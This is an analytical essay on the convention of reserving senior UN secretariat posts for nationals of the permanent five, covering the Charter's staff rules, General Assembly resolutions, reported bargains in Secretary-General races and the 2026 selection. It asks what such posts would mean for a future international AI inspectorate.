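# Senior secretariat posts reserved for great powers, and what they would mean for an AI inspectorate

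## What a reserved post is and which rules it conflicts with

A reserved post is a senior post that by unwritten convention goes to nationals of one state. Several international organisations have such posts, held by nationals of powerful states, although no treaty gives those states a right to them. For example, five French nationals in a row have led the UN's peacekeeping department since 1997. UN critics call the practice ring-fencing.

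Governments may one day want an international inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI) to check whether states keep to limits they have agreed on. The United States and China would matter most to it, and each might ask for a reserved top post as a condition of joining. Having their nationals in those posts might make the two governments accept the inspectorate's findings, or it might let them shape the findings. No such inspectorate exists, so the evidence comes from eighty years of practice in other organisations, beginning with the UN, whose Charter has two articles on the independence and selection of staff.

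### Who appoints senior officials, and what they decide

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation. Member states send delegates to the organisation's meetings to speak and vote for their governments. The secretariat does the preparatory work for the delegates' decisions and carries them out, and in an inspectorate it would also do the inspecting.

Under the Charter chapter on staff, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, the General Assembly of all member states appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, and the Secretary-General appoints everyone else. The Charter's drafters rejected a proposal that political bodies should appoint or confirm senior officials, according to the law professor Meron (1982), in *Charter Powers of the United Nations' Secretary-General with regard to the Secretariat*. In the League of Nations,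 the UN's predecessor, the League's Council had to approve appointments to the secretariat. The UN rule has since gained exceptions. The United Nations' *About the Leadership Team* says the Secretary-General has the final choice "in most cases", with some posts subject to consultation of member states or governing boards.

An under-secretary-general ranks just below the Deputy Secretary-General and usually heads a department. The nearest equivalent at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is a deputy director general, who also runs a department. Officials at this level spend much of their time assigning work, approving drafts and deciding how much money to request. They also have considerable influence over hiring. Under recruitment rules that the Assembly adopted in 1980, printed on the same page as the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the Committee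 of Governmental Experts to Evaluate the Present Structure* (1980), the department concerned ranked the candidates in consultation with the personnel office. If the two agreed on a candidate, that name went forward. Only lasting disagreements went to the Secretary-General or his representative.

Meron thought that department heads with a great power behind them had become "barons". They often got posts for candidates whom governments had urged on them, and the Secretary-General had fairly firm control over the personnel department but much less over the substantive departments. Meron's account is more than forty years old and gives no count of cases. But the mechanism is plausible, so a state with a reserved post may also gain influence over the jobs below it.

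### Articles 100 and 101

Article 100 creates the international civil servant, an official who answers only to the organisation. The Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and they must avoid conduct that might reflect on their position as international officials. Each member state undertakes to respect the international character of these officials' work and not to try to influence how they do it.

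Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff according to regulations set by the General Assembly. The "paramount consideration" in selecting them is the highest standard of efficiency, competence and integrity, but the Secretary-General must also pay "due regard" to recruiting as widely as possible across the world. Meron reads the drafting history as clear only that merit ranks above geography. The drafters never worked out how much geography should count after merit.

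Merit and geography can conflict, for instance when the best two candidates for two jobs come from the same country. A reserved post works against both, because it excludes able candidates from every other member state and narrows the post's geographical basis to a single country. A large state can find somebody competent each time, so the damage to merit may be small in any one appointment. The reservation still conflicts with Article 101, because it selects by nationality first and considers competence only among the remaining candidates.

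### A post, a veto or instructions

"Reserving a post" can mean three rather different bargains, and the Charter treats them differently.

A state may be guaranteed only that one of its nationals will hold the post. The Secretary-General can still choose which national, and could in principle appoint a known critic of that state's government. This arrangement conflicts with Article 101. Carver (2023), in *Ringfencing and the General Assembly*, a briefing for the campaign group Blue Smoke, argues that a pattern of recruiting from particular countries also breaches Article 100, because it reflects on the officials' international standing. That seems a stretch, because Article 100 regulates how officials behave in office and how governments behave towards them, not the officials' nationality.

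A state may also obtain a veto over which of its nationals takes the post. A critic of the government then has no chance, and the holder knows whose approval the job depended on. Whether the Charter allows this is less clear. The Secretary-General is responsible for choosing staff, and governments have promised not to influence him in carrying out his responsibilities, so a government that insists on a name at least comes close to breaching Article 100. Yet consultation over senior jobs is routine, and Meron doubted that a Secretary-General could in practice appoint someone who had failed to win support in it. Secondment complicates the matter further, because the government is lending its own official, who expects to return to government service, and it naturally decides whom to lend. The UN General Assembly's *Human resources management* (1999), resolution 53/221, declares secondment consistent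 with Articles 100 and 101 and urges the Secretary-General to use it more.

Of these, Article 100 plainly forbids only instructions to the holder. The official may not take them, and the government may not try to exert such influence. But an official who expects to return to a ministry can usually guess what the ministry would like, and that guess can affect a decision without any instruction being sent. A state that holds a veto over the appointment can pick someone who will guess well. The lawful or half-lawful bargains may therefore deliver part of what the unlawful one would, and no outsider could prove it.

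### Four decades of objections in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has objected to reserved posts since at least 1980. Carver's briefing collects the wording of these objections, and the table lists the main steps and the 2025 resolution.

| Year | Resolution | What the Assembly asked for | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 35/210 | No post to be the exclusive preserve of any state or group of states | None |
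| 1986 | 41/206 B | Secretary-General to strive to replace under-secretaries-general and assistant secretaries-general with nationals of another country | "Exceptional circumstances", as the Secretary-General judges them |
| 1992 | 46/232 | No national to succeed a compatriot in a senior post; no monopolies on senior posts | "As a general rule" |
| 1999 | 53/221 | The 1980 principle and the 1992 rule together | None for the 1980 principle; "as a general rule" for the rest |
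| 2003–2007 | 57/305, 59/266, 61/244 | The 1999 text, plus a report back to the Assembly | As in 1999 |
| 2017, 2019 | 71/323, 73/341 | No monopolies on senior posts | "As a general rule", covering the whole clause |
| 2021 | 75/325 | Welcome for "ongoing efforts" towards geographical and gender balance | No explicit rule; cites 46/232 and other earlier texts |
| 2025 | 79/327 | Continued efforts towards balance among executive heads | No explicit rule in the paragraph on executive heads |

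The trend is downward, though not smoothly. As early as 1994 the UN General Assembly was writing that it "trusts" the Secretary-General to respect the principle, which is hardly a demand. Carver's chronicle also misses a resolution of 2016, number 70/305, which according to 1 for 8 Billion's *UN documents* included another call for no monopolies. (1 for 8 Billion campaigns for a more open choice of Secretary-General.)

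The words "as a general rule" have mattered most. Carver reports that the permanent five, the states with Security Council vetoes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), tend to insist on them. In the 1999 text, the phrase qualified only the rule against compatriots succeeding each other, while the older principle that no post was any state's preserve had no exceptions. By 2017 the sentence stating that principle without qualification had gone.

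Carver calls this broad use of "as a general rule" new in 2017. The 1992 resolution makes that doubtful, since it also contained no unqualified sentence. Its draft, the UN General Assembly's *Review of the Efficiency of the Administrative and Financial Functioning* (1992), asked that nationals of the same state should not as a rule succeed each other "so that" there should be no monopoly. The adopted text replaced "so that" with "and". One can read the change as making the ban on monopolies independent of the rule on succession, or read "as a general rule" as qualifying both. *The UN's Senior Management Group*, by the campaign group Blue Smoke, paraphrases the resolution without the qualifier.

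Carver argues that a general rule allows occasional exceptions, whereas a reserved post needs an exception at every vacancy, always in favour of the same country. This is right as a matter of language, since five French heads of peacekeeping in succession cannot all be exceptions to the rule. But the Secretary-General makes appointments one at a time and can defend each as an exception that the vacancy required, so the breach is visible only across the series. Carver considers the 1986 wording a much narrower caveat, but it too had a weakness, because it let the Secretary-General decide what counted as exceptional.

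Member states debated the subject again on 9 February 2023. Some wanted the practice ended, including ACT, a group of states that presses for more accountable UN procedures. According to 1 for 8 Billion's *Significant appetite for further reforms in the General Assembly*, Russia's delegation appeared to doubt that the practice existed. Resolution 77/335 followed that September. The UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 79/327, recalled one paragraph of 77/335 and reaffirmed earlier resolutions on balance in the appointment of executive heads. The older clause on monopolies survives there, if at all, only through that general reference to earlier resolutions, and "executive heads" is a narrower group than the "senior posts" of 1999.

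The 2025 resolution also put the Assembly's working group on a three-year cycle on a trial basis. The group will discuss the Secretary-General and other executive heads in the session that opens in September 2027. The current Secretary-General's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have filled many top posts before that discussion starts.

### Why the resolutions changed so little

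Carver argues that the resolutions bind the Secretary-General because Article 101 requires him to appoint staff under the Assembly's regulations. A 1954 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, which Meron discusses, supports this argument. The Court held that the Assembly could at all times limit or control the Secretary-General's powers in staff matters. Meron adds that Secretaries-General normally feel bound to carry out even requests phrased as recommendations. He objected to resolutions that prescribed the details of recruitment, but a ban on monopolies is a very general rule, so his objection probably does not apply to it.

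The Assembly has also given much of this power away. Its resolution 51/226, of 1997, recognised the Secretary-General's discretion to appoint under-secretaries-general and assistant secretaries-general outside the established procedures. In a later case before the UN Appeals Tribunal, *Bertucci v Secretary-General*, the Secretary-General's lawyers called that discretion "vast", as Blue Smoke notes. Resolution 53/221 requires him to use it in conformity with the Charter and the Assembly's mandates, so an Assembly majority could say that he had exceeded it, but could not easily do anything about the appointment. Under the 1954 opinion, the Assembly can make regulations for the staff but has no power to "deal with particular instances", and a post is reserved only through individual appointments.

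None of the clauses on monopolies attaches a penalty either. The firmest of them, from 2003 to 2007, required a report. No appointment lapses because the new holder shares the predecessor's nationality, and no state loses anything by lobbying for its candidate. Each of the permanent five can block a candidate for Secretary-General, so anyone who wants the job, or a second term in it, has a good reason to let those five states keep their posts. A request without a penalty was never likely to achieve much against that incentive.

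None of this law would apply automatically to an AI inspectorate founded under its own treaty. Its founders could copy Article 100 and add rules the Assembly never had, such as one voiding any appointment that breaches rotation. They could equally write the reserved posts into the treaty. That would remove the conflict with the rules on selection, but it would not reduce the danger that officials in those posts take instructions from their governments.

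### Findings posts and support posts

Rank is a poor guide to what a reserved post would be worth in an inspectorate, because some senior officials work on findings while others of equal rank do not. A finding is the inspectorate's formal conclusion on whether a state has kept its obligations. A findings post is one whose holder drafts, reviews or approves findings, and a support post is a senior post outside that work, for example in management or technical assistance. The strongest findings posts carry sign-off, which means the inspectorate cannot issue a finding without the holder's approval. One official can then refuse to sign and so block a finding that a state has broken its obligations.

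Even a head of administration could weaken inspections, by using control of hiring and travel money to leave a team short of people. Meron's "barons" show how much influence control over appointments can give. But this influence is slow and indirect. It weakens inspections in general more easily than it changes a particular conclusion, and the inspectors left short of staff are likely to notice. Someone who reviews drafts, however, can soften one sentence about one country, and perhaps only two or three colleagues will ever see the earlier version.

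The same bargain therefore has very different consequences for support posts and for posts that carry sign-off. A government that vetoes candidates for a support post gets an official it trusts, some patronage and probably a good view of the organisation's internal affairs. If it has the same veto over a post that carries sign-off, it chooses the person who can block a finding against it. Most of the UN departments that critics list as reserved run operations or programmes and do not rule on whether states have met their obligations, so their history is better evidence of how states hold on to posts than of how the holder of a post can affect a finding.

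## The UN Secretariat and the five permanent members

Nationals of each of the five permanent members have led at least one senior office in the UN Secretariat for many years. The table lists the six best-known cases and names the heads from each state in chronological order.

| Post | State | Since | Heads from that state | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political affairs | United States | 2007 | B. Lynn Pascoe, Jeffrey Feltman, Rosemary DiCarlo (from 2018) | 3 |
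| Peace operations | France | 1997 | Bernard Miyet, Jean-Marie Guéhenno, Alain Le Roy, Hervé Ladsous, Jean-Pierre Lacroix (from 2017) | 5 |
| Humanitarian affairs | United Kingdom | 2007 | John Holmes, Valerie Amos, Stephen O'Brien, Mark Lowcock, Martin Griffiths, Tom Fletcher (from 2024) | 6 |
| Economic and social affairs | China | 2007 | Sha Zukang, Wu Hongbo, Liu Zhenmin, Li Junhua (from 2022) | 4 |
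| Counter-terrorism | Russia | 2017 | Vladimir Voronkov, Alexandre Zouev (acting) | 2 |
| UN Office at Geneva or at Vienna | Russia | 1993 | Vladimir Petrovsky and Sergei Ordzhonikidze (Geneva), Yury Fedotov (Vienna), Tatiana Valovaya (Geneva, from 2019) | 4 |

Published counts of these officials differ. *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, has figures to 2024 and puts the number of French heads of peacekeeping at six, but the names come to five. Lynch (2024), in *The UN's big power job monopoly*, counted five Britons in the humanitarian post, which was correct in June 2024, before Fletcher's appointment made it six. Zouev's position is less settled than the others because in April 2026 the United Nations listed him only as acting head of counter-terrorism.

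Russia's claim on the UN's European offices has moved between Geneva and Vienna. A Russian ran the Geneva office until 2011, another ran the Vienna office from 2010 to 2020, and a third has run the Geneva office since 2019. Russia seems to have a claim to a post of a certain rank, whatever the office does.

Different permanent members have held the political affairs post, and the American hold on it is fairly recent. The journalist Jaura (2026), summarising research by 1 for 8 Billion, writes that a national of one of the five has led that office or a predecessor for all but two of the 74 years since 1952. The exception was Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria, from 2005 to 2007.

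Five of the six arrangements began in a year when a new Secretary-General took office, either 1997 (Kofi Annan), 2007 (Ban Ki-moon) or 2017 (António Guterres). This timing also suggests that governments bargained for posts while choosing the Secretary-General. But a new Secretary-General replaces much of the senior team anyway, so the timing would be similar if each had simply wanted good relations with the five permanent members.

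By convention, however, no national of the five permanent members becomes Secretary-General. The National attributes this to concern that a major power could exert undue influence over the institution. Like the reserved posts, the exclusion has no basis in the Charter.

### Thirty posts, of which some are reserved

The NYU study found at least 30 posts at the two senior ranks, under-secretary-general and assistant secretary-general, that more than one national of the same state had held since Ban took office in 2007. It covered the Secretariat, peace operations and the UN's funds and programmes, but not the specialised agencies, which are legally separate organisations.

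Of these, 23 were in the Secretariat, about 15 per cent of its funded posts at those ranks. Eleven were in peace operations, nearly a fifth of senior field posts. Western European and other states, the UN regional group that in practice includes the United States, accounted for 21 of the 30. Asia-Pacific states had five, Russia two, and Africa and Latin America one each.

The study's text gives the United States 13 posts, but its table lists 12, and the regional totals add up only with 12. The United Kingdom had five, Russia two, and France and China one each, so the permanent five together had 21 posts. The longest American run is outside the Secretariat proper, at the UN children's fund, UNICEF, which eight Americans in succession have led since 1947. Six have led the World Food Programme since 1992.

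Fewer than 30 posts are actually reserved. A post makes the list if two compatriots have held it, and ten of the 30 had exactly two. Two Canadians in Cyprus or two Indians at the environment programme's New York office could be coincidence. Some entries also have a practical explanation. For example, eight Ethiopians led the UN force in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, but Ethiopia supplied most of that force's troops. Ten of the 30 runs of same-nationality appointments had ended by the time of the study.

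The case for a deliberate pattern is much stronger at the top of the list. Apart from Italy, which held the Vienna office for 18 years, the permanent five had the longest runs. NYU's researchers write that Ban allocated several of the main departments to particular states at the start of his term and that Guterres kept the arrangement. They also cite the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, which wrote in a 2011 report that no post is formally reserved but that historical patterns suggest no Secretary-General has been immune to political pressure over appointments.

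Lynch also reports an NYU finding that the permanent five received more than 20 per cent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, although they make up about 3 per cent of the membership. More than half of those appointments went to Americans and a quarter to Britons. The comparison with membership makes the imbalance look as large as possible, since the United States alone owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. A government that pays that much can argue for more than one job in 193, but it has a weaker case for getting the same job each time.

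### How governments ask for posts

Much of the recent evidence on bargaining comes from *Backroom Deals* (Donaldson and Carver, 2026), which 1 for 8 Billion published on 24 June 2026. According to Jaura, the 41-page report draws on UN histories, memoirs, and interviews or exchanges with more than 40 people, including former senior officials, diplomats, campaign advisers, academics and journalists. Six had been candidates for Secretary-General in 2016. Many asked for anonymity, written records are scarce, and Donaldson and Carver concede that they cannot establish every case beyond dispute.

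PassBlue's *Backroom Deals Behind Secretary-General Candidate Races*, a summary of the research by members of the campaign, reports 13 attempts to trade support for a candidate for a senior job, about half of them apparently successful. Every permanent member appears in at least one. The success rate means little, because a Secretary-General who refused a demand has reason to publicize it, while the parties to a successful deal have every reason to keep quiet. The campaign also wants the practice to end, and made the same case ten years earlier under its former name, 1 for 7 Billion, in *No backroom deals, an end to monopoly* (2016). Its advocacy does not make the interviews false, but nobody outside the project can check the anonymous ones.

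The bargaining takes place around the Security Council's straw polls, informal secret votes in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots. A candidate who receives a "discourage" on a red ballot knows that a veto is likely, but usually can't be sure whose. Articles in PassBlue treat this as the most dangerous moment, because the candidate has to guess which government is objecting and what would satisfy it.

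Governments seldom make these requests bluntly. In Envoy's *Murky Backroom Deals Keep Secretary-General Selection Process in the Shadows*, Donaldson recounts that former candidates told him off the record that the conversations "won't be vulgar" but will indicate a government's red lines. Sometimes there is no request, only a shared expectation that the winner owes a favour. This makes it hard even for participants to tell what was agreed. A candidate may promise nothing and still feel bound, and a government may believe it has a promise that the candidate never meant to give.

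The next table sorts eight reported exchanges by strength of evidence. "Documented" means a published history or a named participant describes what happened. "Alleged" means the 2026 report or accounts of it describe a request, often citing anonymous sources. "Inferred" means the claim depends mainly on the order of events.

| Year | Candidate and state | What the state wanted | What happened | Evidence |
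|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | U Thant, France | A Frenchman as chief of staff | Thant refused | Documented |
| 1971 | Kurt Waldheim, China | A senior political post | Waldheim created one and gave it to a Chinese national | Inferred |
| 1996 | Kofi Annan, France | Peacekeeping | Annan appointed a Frenchman | Alleged |
| 2006 | Ban Ki-moon, France | Peacekeeping | Ban kept the French head and later appointed two more | Alleged |
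| 2006 | Ban Ki-moon, United States | A senior political post | An American took over political affairs | Alleged |
| 2006 | Ban Ki-moon, United Kingdom | Political affairs | A Briton took over humanitarian affairs | Alleged |
| 2016 | António Guterres, Russia | A senior post at headquarters in New York | Guterres created the Office of Counter-Terrorism under a Russian | Feltman's proposal documented; exchange for support alleged |
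| 2016 | António Guterres, Spain | A post for a Spaniard | A Spaniard became senior policy adviser | Alleged |

The Waldheim case is the weakest. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2025) records that China vetoed Waldheim in 1971 and then abstained. A promised post would explain the change, but so would China's failure to find a better candidate. When Waldheim sought a second term in 1976, China again vetoed him before abstaining, so anything he gave Beijing in 1971 had not secured its dependable support.

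France's dealings with three Secretaries-General are better recorded. In 1961 France pressed Thant to make Philippe de Seynes his chief of staff. Thant replied that France was free to veto his own appointment, according to *U Thant*, a chapter in a history of the Secretariat on a UN website. France dropped the demand. Thant made a small concession that December by including a French national among the eight "principal advisers" he appointed, but the group met only every month or so and he let it lapse within a year.

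France had much more success in 1996. IPS's *Kofi Annan Leads Race for Secretary-General* (1996) reported that by 12 December, after seven straw polls, Annan had the support of 14 of the Council's 15 members, and France was believed to be the only permanent member against him. The Council recommended him the next day. Annan then gave his old department, peacekeeping, to a Frenchman. This sequence closely fits the alleged bargain. It fits almost as well with France giving up because it was isolated, and Annan might have chosen a French national afterwards to repair the relationship.

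Ten years later France reportedly made the same demand of Ban. A Frenchman already held the job, so Ban only had to leave him there. In that race the British reportedly regarded the political affairs department as theirs, but the Americans also wanted a senior political post. Both could not have the department, and the United Kingdom settled for humanitarian affairs, which it has kept ever since. According to Jaura, the United States also urged Ban to remove several senior officials from Annan's team.

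The Spanish case shows that an elected member of the Council can ask for a senior post too. Spain held one of the ten non-permanent seats in 2016. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, declined to comment on the alleged deal.

If these accounts are broadly right, a state has to bargain hard for a post only once. The arrangement can then last without any promise to keep it, because the next Secretary-General inherits a department with a French or American head, and replacing that person with someone from another country looks like an act against France or the United States.

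### The Office of Counter-Terrorism

The 2016 bargain with Russia changed how the Secretariat was organised, and a participant has described part of it under his own name. Russia had said it would prefer a woman from Eastern Europe as Secretary-General, but Guterres, a Portuguese man, became the leading candidate. According to Jaura's account of the 2026 report, Moscow wanted a Russian in a senior post at headquarters in New York, but the most influential departments already had French, American and Chinese heads.

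Feltman, then the American head of political affairs, told the report's researchers that Guterres discussed the problem with him. Feltman suggested moving counter-terrorism from his own department to a separate office under a new under-secretary-general. Guterres created the office in 2017, with the General Assembly's approval, and appointed Voronkov, a Russian diplomat, to lead it.

Feltman is a good witness to the proposal, since he made it and his department lost work through it. But he also had a motive of his own, because a new post for Russia meant that an American could keep leading political affairs. His account does not establish that Guterres promised Moscow the post before the vote, or that Russia would have vetoed him without it. Those claims rest on the report's other sources.

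The new office may well have been a sensible idea, and the 2026 report does not claim otherwise. It objects that the need for a Russian under-secretary-general helped determine the structure. The same thing reportedly happened when Guterres reorganised political affairs and peacekeeping. He had to keep two top posts, one for an American and one for a Frenchman, which limited how far he could combine the two departments. 1 for 8 Billion's *New Report Reveals Backroom Deals between Former Candidates and Powerful Countries* warns that promises of this kind would freeze the present structure, because merging two departments eliminates a post that some government considers its own.

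The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Leadership* describes an office that coordinates UN counter-terrorism work and helps states build their own capacity. Its head sits on the Secretary-General's Executive Committee and Senior Management Group, but does not rule on whether states have kept their obligations. In an inspectorate, this would be a support post with a place in senior management. The post gave Russia rank, information and some say in priorities, but no power to block a finding.

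The lesson about structure is probably more useful to designers of an AI inspectorate. If the founders run out of suitable posts, they can create another, and a large state may accept it. But the new post will bring an extra department that later directors will find very hard to abolish.

### What the Secretary-General can still refuse

A government with a reserved post does not always choose who fills it. When the humanitarian job became vacant in 2021, the British government put forward its official nominees. Guterres rejected them and appointed Griffiths, who was also British, had been the UN's envoy in Yemen and had long experience of humanitarian work. Griffiths said afterwards that he was "very pleased" his government had not supported him, and called the arrangement "a very strange system".

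The appointment came in May 2021, a few weeks before the Council backed Guterres for a second term. He still needed British support, and Britain did not block him. Presumably the British government cared more about the post going to a Briton than about which Briton got it, or at least did not think the choice was worth a public fight. One case cannot establish a rule, but it shows that a Secretary-General can agree to give a post to a state's national without giving that state a veto over the candidate.

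He did not go as far as appointing someone from outside the United Kingdom, then or in 2024. When Griffiths left, the UN invited applications from around the world. Lynch reported in June 2024 that another Briton was all but certain to be chosen, and listed possible candidates from both main British parties. The job went to Fletcher, a former British ambassador. Britain had meanwhile cut its aid budget, which weakened the original argument for British leadership, but the convention remained just as firm.

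The permanent five have a more explicit power over the appointment of the UN's special representatives, who lead its diplomatic and field missions. According to Lynch, the Secretary-General writes to the five to announce the person he intends to appoint. If one of them objects, he withdraws the name and looks for another candidate. The United States blocked Salam Fayyad, a Palestinian politician, as envoy to Libya, and Russia blocked Nicholas Kay, a British diplomat, for the same job. A permanent member can therefore veto other countries' nationals without having any claim to the post itself. An inspectorate could give states the same veto by accident if it let the practice of consultation grow.

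The more a candidate for Secretary-General wants the job, the harder it is for him to refuse the permanent members' requests for senior posts. In 1966 U Thant was vague about whether he would accept a second term, and he obtained full control over his senior appointments in return for staying. Few candidates have that leverage, because most have spent months campaigning and a permanent member can end the campaign with one vote.

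Governments can also press for posts after a Secretary-General is selected. Fletcher has described a donor that said it would like to give more money, then asked for a private talk and told him, "We want these three jobs." So even a Secretary-General who made no promises may later face the same demands from the governments that pay for the work.

### What the holders do in office

Wu Hongbo, who led the Department of Economic and Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017, has provided the clearest evidence that the holder of a reserved post can use it to serve his government. In December 2018, after leaving the UN, he described on a China Central Television programme how he had got UN security officers to remove Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany whom China regarded as a terrorist. Isa had come to UN headquarters in April 2017 for a forum on indigenous peoples, for which Wu's department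 provided the secretariat. Wu told the audience that a Chinese national working for the UN should defend China's interests when its sovereignty and security are at stake.

Wu was speaking to a home audience and had an incentive to sound bold. But security officers did escort Isa out, and Wu's stated principle contradicts Article 100. Wu could have done what he described without an order from Beijing, because he knew what his government thought of Isa and ran the department that controlled access to the meeting.

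The head of economic and social affairs holds a support post, as defined here, and Wu's intervention concerned whether one man could enter a building. An AI inspectorate would make many decisions of that size, such as which outside experts to invite or which whistleblowers to meet. A senior management official could make some of them without any involvement in draft findings.

Holders of these posts who went against their governments are harder to find, partly because independence exercised quietly leaves no record. Feltman is a mild example. In August 2012 Ban attended a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Tehran, although the United States had raised concerns about the visit and Israel's prime minister had asked him not to go. Feltman, who had left the US State Department for the UN only weeks before, travelled with Ban and joined his meeting with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.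 He was doing his UN job on a trip Washington disliked, but he did not choose to oppose Washington, since the decision to go was Ban's and a political adviser who refused to accompany him would have been of little use.

Griffiths, another partial case, publicly criticised a convention that benefited his country, and he did not owe his job to his government. This supports the distinction between reserving a post for a nationality and letting that country's government veto the person, though criticising an appointments system is much easier than signing a finding that one's own country has broken a treaty.

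According to Jaura, the 2026 report accepts that many officials with this kind of backing have shown considerable independence. NYU's researchers see the danger in matters that concern the official's own country, especially if the official expects to return there. That seems about right, and it suggests that an average record of independence would not be very reassuring, because an official can be impartial about most states and still fail on the one case for which his government wanted him there.

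### Whether the posts make governments accept the UN

Russians have headed the UN office in Geneva or Vienna since 1993 and the UN counter-terrorism office since 2017. Russia's foreign ministry nevertheless describes the Secretariat as a Western instrument. In June 2026 Kirill Logvinov, head of the ministry's department for international organisations, said the next Secretary-General should end Western dominance there. His examples included a deputy secretary-general with a British passport, Britons in charge of policy and humanitarian affairs, an American in charge of political affairs and a French citizen in charge of peacekeeping (Mail.ru, 2026, relaying the news agency TASS). He argued that this imbalance affects whose voices the Secretariat hears.

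Logvinov's examples left out the Russian posts. The omission is unsurprising, since he was making a case, but it also shows that such a government judges the matter by comparing its posts with those of its rivals. A Russian position paper on the selection, which allAfrica carried in April 2026, accused a Western minority of seizing key posts and taking orders from its capitals. It also made a candidate's willingness to cooperate on staff representation one of the tests for Russian support. Moscow therefore objects to the present division of posts while seeking a larger share for itself.

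The Secretary-General's listing of Russian armed forces for sexual violence in the war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of whether a country that holds senior posts will accept a finding against it. Russia categorically rejected the listing and disputed the evidence, according to a United Nations transcript of a Russian press appearance. Having Russians in senior posts at the UN's Geneva and counter-terrorism offices plainly did not make the finding acceptable to Russia. However, neither office is known to have had a part in the listing, so the episode does not show whether Russia would have believed a report that a Russian official had reviewed.

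The United States holds more of the posts than any other country. Sengupta writes in *UN secretary general race turns chaotic amid global power rivalries* that President Trump has repeatedly attacked the UN, withdrawn from numerous UN agreements and cut its funding. The organisation is $6.5 billion in arrears, largely because of those cuts. An American still runs political affairs, and Americans have long led UNICEF and the World Food Programme.

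The relationship might have been worse without the posts. Washington might have left more UN bodies, or Moscow might have vetoed Guterres in 2016. We can't rule this out, because neither government has ever gone without a senior post for long enough to compare. But the record is evidence against the stronger claim that a state with its own people in senior posts will keep paying and defer to reports it dislikes. So is China's second veto of Waldheim. The posts seem more like something a state receives in return for joining and then regards as its due.

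A reserved post might still help an AI inspectorate get the United States and China to join, which may be the hardest step. But the UN's experience gives little reason to expect the post to keep them in after the first finding against them.

### The 2026 selection

By 4 December 2026 the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. A winner needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The Associated Press reported these results for the four leading candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November (*UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, Business Standard).

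| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough votes but faced two likely vetoes. The numbers come from leaks, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) notes. Nusseibeh entered the race only in October. Three permanent members opposed her on 20 November, and one did ten days later. Nobody outside the Council knows which governments changed their votes or why.

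The Council was by now using red ballots, so candidates were under the kind of pressure that the 2026 report describes. Donaldson thinks it "highly likely" that governments are again trading support for favours, but he bases that on past practice. Press accounts of the race do not identify any government that has demanded a specific job, though Russia's public test on staff representation comes closest.

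Grynspan, Rodrigues Birkett, María Fernanda Espinosa and Michelle Bachelet, who has since withdrawn, endorsed principles from the 1 for 8 Billion campaign that include independence over senior appointments. Grossi and Macky Sall had not signed by the summer, though Grossi called the principles "common sense". The pledge carries no penalty, but it gives a candidate a respectable reason to refuse a request, and a public promise may be awkward to break. The ACT group of states, which invited the campaign to brief its ambassadors in July, has said it will keep advocating a merit-based process, but its members cannot override a veto.

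The Council has decided late before, recommending Waldheim on 21 December 1971 and Annan on 13 December 1996. This time the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that the Council may have to make contingency plans, and some diplomats speculate that one of the current under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker. Several of the most senior hold the posts in the first table. Choosing one of them would put a national of a permanent member in charge of the Secretariat, at least temporarily, and set aside the convention that nationals of the five do not serve as Secretary-General.

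## The Soviet posts at the UN and the proposal for a three-member leadership

The permanent five first divided senior posts among themselves in 1946, when the Secretariat was weeks old. *‘A Force for Peace’* (Ravndal, 2015), a history of Trygve Lie's time as Secretary-General, reports that they decided each would appoint one Assistant Secretary-General, then the rank directly below Lie's. Lie, who had become the first Secretary-General on 2 February, wrote in his memoirs, *In the Cause of Peace* (1954), that he first heard of the understanding from Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Vyshinsky told him that a Soviet national was to run Security Council affairs.

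### The first eight departments

| Department | First head | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council affairs | Arkady Sobolev | Soviet Union |
| Administrative and financial services | John Hutson | United States |
| Economic affairs | David Owen | United Kingdom |
| Social affairs | Henri Laugier | France |
| Trusteeship | Victor Hoo | China |
| Legal affairs | Ivan Kerno | Czechoslovakia |
| Public information | Benjamin Cohen | Chile |
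| Conference and general services | Adrian Pelt | Netherlands |

The Charter gave Lie the power to make all eight appointments, but the great powers had settled the nationality of five department heads before he could consider anyone. He announced Sobolev's appointment on 17 February. The Otago Daily Times' *Administrative Staff* (1946) reported that Sobolev was 43 and came straight from the Soviet embassy in London.

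Lie had more freedom one level down, where the bargain among the five did not apply. Venkatachar (1961), in *Organization at the top level*, noted for a UN committee of experts that the original structure had a second echelon of principal directors under the Assistant Secretaries-General. Lie's announcement of 17 February also named two officials with the rank of director, Owen and the American lawyer Abraham Feller. Owen began as Lie's executive assistant before moving to economic affairs, and Feller became general counsel. Lie came to depend on officials of this rank.

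The League of Nations had worked similarly. Each great power expected one of its nationals to be an under-secretary-general, and Germany made such a post a condition of joining. *The International Civil Service* (Manueco-Jenkins, 1964) quotes a historian of the League who called the great powers' claim to these posts "an unwritten right". Smaller members resented the under-secretaries, whom they saw as diplomats working for their own governments, so in 1932 the League's Assembly gave the under-secretaries administrative work by putting them in charge of sections of the secretariat. Holding the posts did not keep the great powers in the League. The German and Japanese officials resigned when their governments withdrew in 1933, as did the Italian in 1937. The Soviet official left in 1939, when the League expelled his country.

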